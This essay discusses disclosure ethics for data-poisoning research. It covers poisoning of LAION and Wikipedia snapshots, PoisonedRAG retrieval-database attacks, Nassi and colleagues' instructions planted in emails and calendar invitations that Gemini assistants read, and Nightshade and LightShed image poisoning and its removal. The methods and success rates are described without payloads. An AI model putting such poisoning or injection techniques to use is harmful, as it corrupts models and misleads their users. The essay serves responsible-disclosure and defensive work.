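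"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" measured the effect on a model by altering only its own copy of LAION-400M and training an image classifier on it. For each target, it replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, all from domains that anyone could have bought for a total of $1,000. In one test, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to 60 per cent of the target images. In another, a safety filter wrongly flagged about 90 per cent of the targets as unsafe.

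"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" used 18 months of Wikipedia's public edit history to estimate how long vandalism survives, and its researchers made no edits themselves. They write that planting bad edits would have given a more accurate answer but would have been unethical. The "Hypocrite Commits" researchers, by contrast, had sent flawed patches to Linux developers, who also check other people's contributions. Relying on past edits made the Wikipedia estimate rougher, but it was still good enough to show that the attack was worth preventing.

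The team also looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains this way, and found no malicious case in two datasets. One suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

### What the dataset hosts did

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets and suggested publishing a SHA-256 hash for each image. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. They also gave img2dataset, the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains, an option to check hashes, and they stored backup hashes for datasets they had in nearly original form.

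| Datasets | Position reported in the 2024 version of the paper |
|---|---|
| LAION-400M, LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi, LAION-1B-nolang, CC3M, CC12M | Released hashes after the notice |
| PubFig, FaceScrub | Already had hashes, but most download scripts ignored them |
| COYO-700M | Had only a looser fingerprint, which an attacker can fool |
| VGG Face | No hashes |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC | Came out after the preprint, without hashes |

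The six adoptions among the ten datasets reflect the decisions of only two organizations. Four of the six datasets belong to LAION. The other two come from Google, where five of the paper's nine authors worked, counting Google DeepMind, so the researchers could approach colleagues there. The three newer datasets suggest that public warnings do not reliably reach people building later ones.

Publishing hashes does not protect people who skip the check, and they have a good reason to skip it, because it can discard many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, though most had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because, according to the researchers,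 many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the snapshot problem before the paper came out. The paper reports no change to the snapshots. One suggested defence was to hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. According to the researchers, waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that volunteers catch from 50 to 90 per cent.

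The paper gives no dates for any of these notices, so readers cannot calculate a disclosure window.

In the public meta-review, the committee raised no ethical concern. It objected that the attack worked only where "standard integrity protection measures are absent", and so exposed no new weakness. The authors replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these measures, and compared the attack to familiar software flaws that remain dangerous because people do not always use the known defence. The committee made a fair point about novelty, but it does not affect the duty to notify, because a maintainer who has forgotten a standard precaution needs the warning as much as one who faces a new attack.

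### Attacks on copies of a retrieval database

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A retriever selects the few texts in a database that best match the question, and the model bases its answer on them. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker who can add a few texts to the database can choose the answer to a particular question. With five planted texts per question among 2.7 million genuine ones, the attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time on one standard set of questions. Defences that reword the question or look for unnatural text did not stop it.

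Zou and colleagues ran their experiments on their own copies of public text collections, so no customer of a real product received a false answer. They name Bing Search, Google Search with AI Overviews and Perplexity as real products that use retrieval. They also tested three applications, including a chatbot built on Wikipedia, and their code is public.

PoisonedRAG assumes that the attacker can get texts into the database. To show that this is realistic, it cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia documents. That estimate applies to a database built from a Wikipedia snapshot. It is weak evidence that an attacker could do the same through a commercial search engine, which collects pages on its own schedule and may rank an unknown site too low for the model to read it.

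*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes poisoning somewhat easier by using only one planted text per question. It tests the attack on datasets. Improvements like this make real attacks easier without identifying a vulnerable product.

The closest comparable attack on a live product is by Nassi and colleagues, who planted instructions in emails and calendar invitations that Google's Gemini assistants then read. They knew which company to tell, and Google could watch the attack on video. Google would have learned from a report based only on PoisonedRAG that retrieval can be poisoned, but not whether its own ranking and filters would stop the planted text.

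Testing a public search product in the same way is riskier than testing an assistant, because strangers may see the planted page. Authors could limit the risk by planting a harmless falsehood about an invented person, whom nobody else would search for, and removing the page afterwards. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy asks authors who experiment on other people's live systems to consider whether they might confuse users or waste staff time. Even a page about an invented person could confuse users slightly and waste a little staff time.

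### When a laboratory result creates a duty to notify

The IEEE S&P duty covers vulnerabilities in "deployed systems", but this should not exempt an attack just because it was carried out only in the laboratory. Carlini and colleagues poisoned only their own copy of a dataset, but they knew that particular datasets were exposed because they had confirmed that the domains were for sale and that people were still downloading the images. That knowledge is a better test of whether the duty applies than whether the researchers attacked a live system.

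By this test, the duty to notify begins once researchers have evidence about a particular product or source. A paper that shows a weakness in retrieval as a method creates no duty to notify every company that uses retrieval, even if it names a product as an example. Zou and colleagues mention that Nvidia's ChatRTX uses a publicly available retriever by default. A team that made its attack work against that retriever, in the product's default configuration, should tell Nvidia, because it would have learned something about software that people run. If the attack also depended on a gap in how a website accepts contributions, the team should report that gap to the website separately.

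One objection is that this gives authors a reason not to test real products. A team that never tests one never has a duty to disclose, while attackers can use the public code to run the test themselves. The objection has some merit, and it is a reason to send a courtesy notice to the companies a paper names as users of the method, even without evidence that their products are vulnerable. Sending a notice takes little effort, but a vague one is of limited use to the recipient, so it should include the defences that failed and any that helped.

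Authors have to consider misuse even when they have no duty to notify. The IEEE S&P passage on new modes of attack makes no exception for attacks tested on copies. At NDSS, a laboratory result could count as a "potentially high-impact vulnerability" if it applied to widely used software, but the organizers leave that judgement to authors and reviewers.

### Nightshade, a poisoning tool for artists

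Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago wanted people to use their attack, Nightshade, while most researchers who publish attacks worry that people will use them. Nightshade alters pictures in ways that people can hardly see, so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong meaning of a word. In tests on the team's own copies of models, fewer than 100 such pictures could control what Stable Diffusion's newest model produced for one prompt. When the team attacked 250 words at once, the model's pictures got worse even for unrelated requests.

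The researchers released Nightshade as an application for ordinary computers, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in five days. The researchers argue that artists have no other way to enforce a request that companies not collect their pictures, because compliance is voluntary and nobody can reliably detect a violation. If some pictures damage the models trained on them, ignoring these requests becomes expensive, and companies have a reason to buy licences instead.

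The damage is hard to confine to companies that deserve it. Poisoning the phrase "fantasy art" also spoiled the model's pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy painter whose name the attack did not target. The model's customers get wrong pictures although they had no say in its training data. A careful developer may unknowingly collect a protected picture that somebody has reposted on a site that allows collection. The attack needs no special access to the model, so a vandal can use it as easily as an artist can.

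Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI, Stability.ai, Google and Meta knew about the work before the paper came out, but do not say when the companies learned of it or whether they replied. The preprint appeared in October 2023 and the conference met in May 2024, so the companies may have known before the preprint, or learned of the work only between the preprint and the conference.

A normal disclosure window would have made little sense here, because it gives the vendor time to remove the flaw, and the researchers wanted the flaw to remain. But with early notice, a developer could have kept a clean version of its model and stopped collecting work from artists who had refused. The tool was meant to bring about the second step, which is a good argument for giving notice even when researchers hope that no technical fix will follow.

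The committee's public meta-review lists no concerns. It describes the attack both as a risk to models and as a possible way to protect intellectual property.

### LightShed and the pictures already online

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), a USENIX Security paper, describes a method that detects and removes the protective changes that tools such as Nightshade make to images. The method detected images altered by Nightshade with 99.98 per cent accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student. The flawed system in this case belongs to academics, and artists depend on it.

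Removing Nightshade's poison from pictures undermines the tool more than detecting it alone. Shan and colleagues had argued that Nightshade would work even if companies learned to detect it, since a company that discarded every suspicious picture would be doing what the artist wanted. LightShed makes the pictures usable for training again (University of Cambridge, 2025), so a company no longer has to choose between a damaged model and a smaller dataset.

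The Chicago team could respond with a stronger version, but it would protect only pictures that artists process afterwards. Artists can replace the files on their own websites, but copies that others have already downloaded keep the old protection, just as downloaded copies of an open-weight model keep an old flaw. A long disclosure window would therefore have done little for existing pictures, but it could have helped with new ones and would have given the team time to prepare a warning for artists who use the tool.

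Foerster's main argument for publishing is that "we must let creatives know that they are still at risk," as she told the University of Cambridge. Her co-authors' laboratory says the existing tools offer a false sense of protection (TU Darmstadt, *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25*, 2025). That is a serious harm, because an artist who trusts a broken tool may post work they would otherwise have kept offline. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, who leads the laboratory, calls the result an opportunity to develop better protection together (Research in Germany, *Light in the darkness*, 2025).

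Artists could reply that the paper also informs the companies they are trying to keep out and removes a deterrent before a replacement exists. Much of Nightshade's value came from making companies unsure what they were collecting. But secrecy would not have preserved that uncertainty for long, because LightShed was trained on publicly available examples, and an AI company could have made its own examples with the Nightshade application. On balance, publication seems right, provided that the warning reaches artists no later than it reaches companies.

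The LightShed team was more cautious with its code than the Nightshade team was with its tool. The LightShed website offers the code only by email request and only for research. This will deter somebody who wants to strip the protection from a few pictures, but an AI company's engineers could probably rebuild the method from the paper. USENIX has since made it easier to withhold code. Under the 2027 call, authors can give artifacts to reviewers in confidence and state that they will not publish them because of the risk of misuse.

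Academics who maintain a protection tool count as vendors for disclosure purposes because they can repair it. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that ordinary image-editing models can remove several kinds of protection, and the researchers disclosed this to the creators of the affected schemes. The researchers expect the threat to grow as the models improve, so the creators will need new designs more than a quick repair.

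The academic creators of a protection scheme are easy to notify of an attack, because their paper usually lists an address. Notifying them complicates anonymous review, though, because they are also obvious reviewers for a paper that defeats the scheme. A creator who has received a private report will recognise the submission and know who wrote it. USENIX prohibits authors from declaring a conflict of interest for adversarial reasons, and its chairs may remove a declared conflict if the reviewer is merely a competitor. Authors who have notified a likely reviewer should therefore tell the chairs and let them decide who reads the paper.
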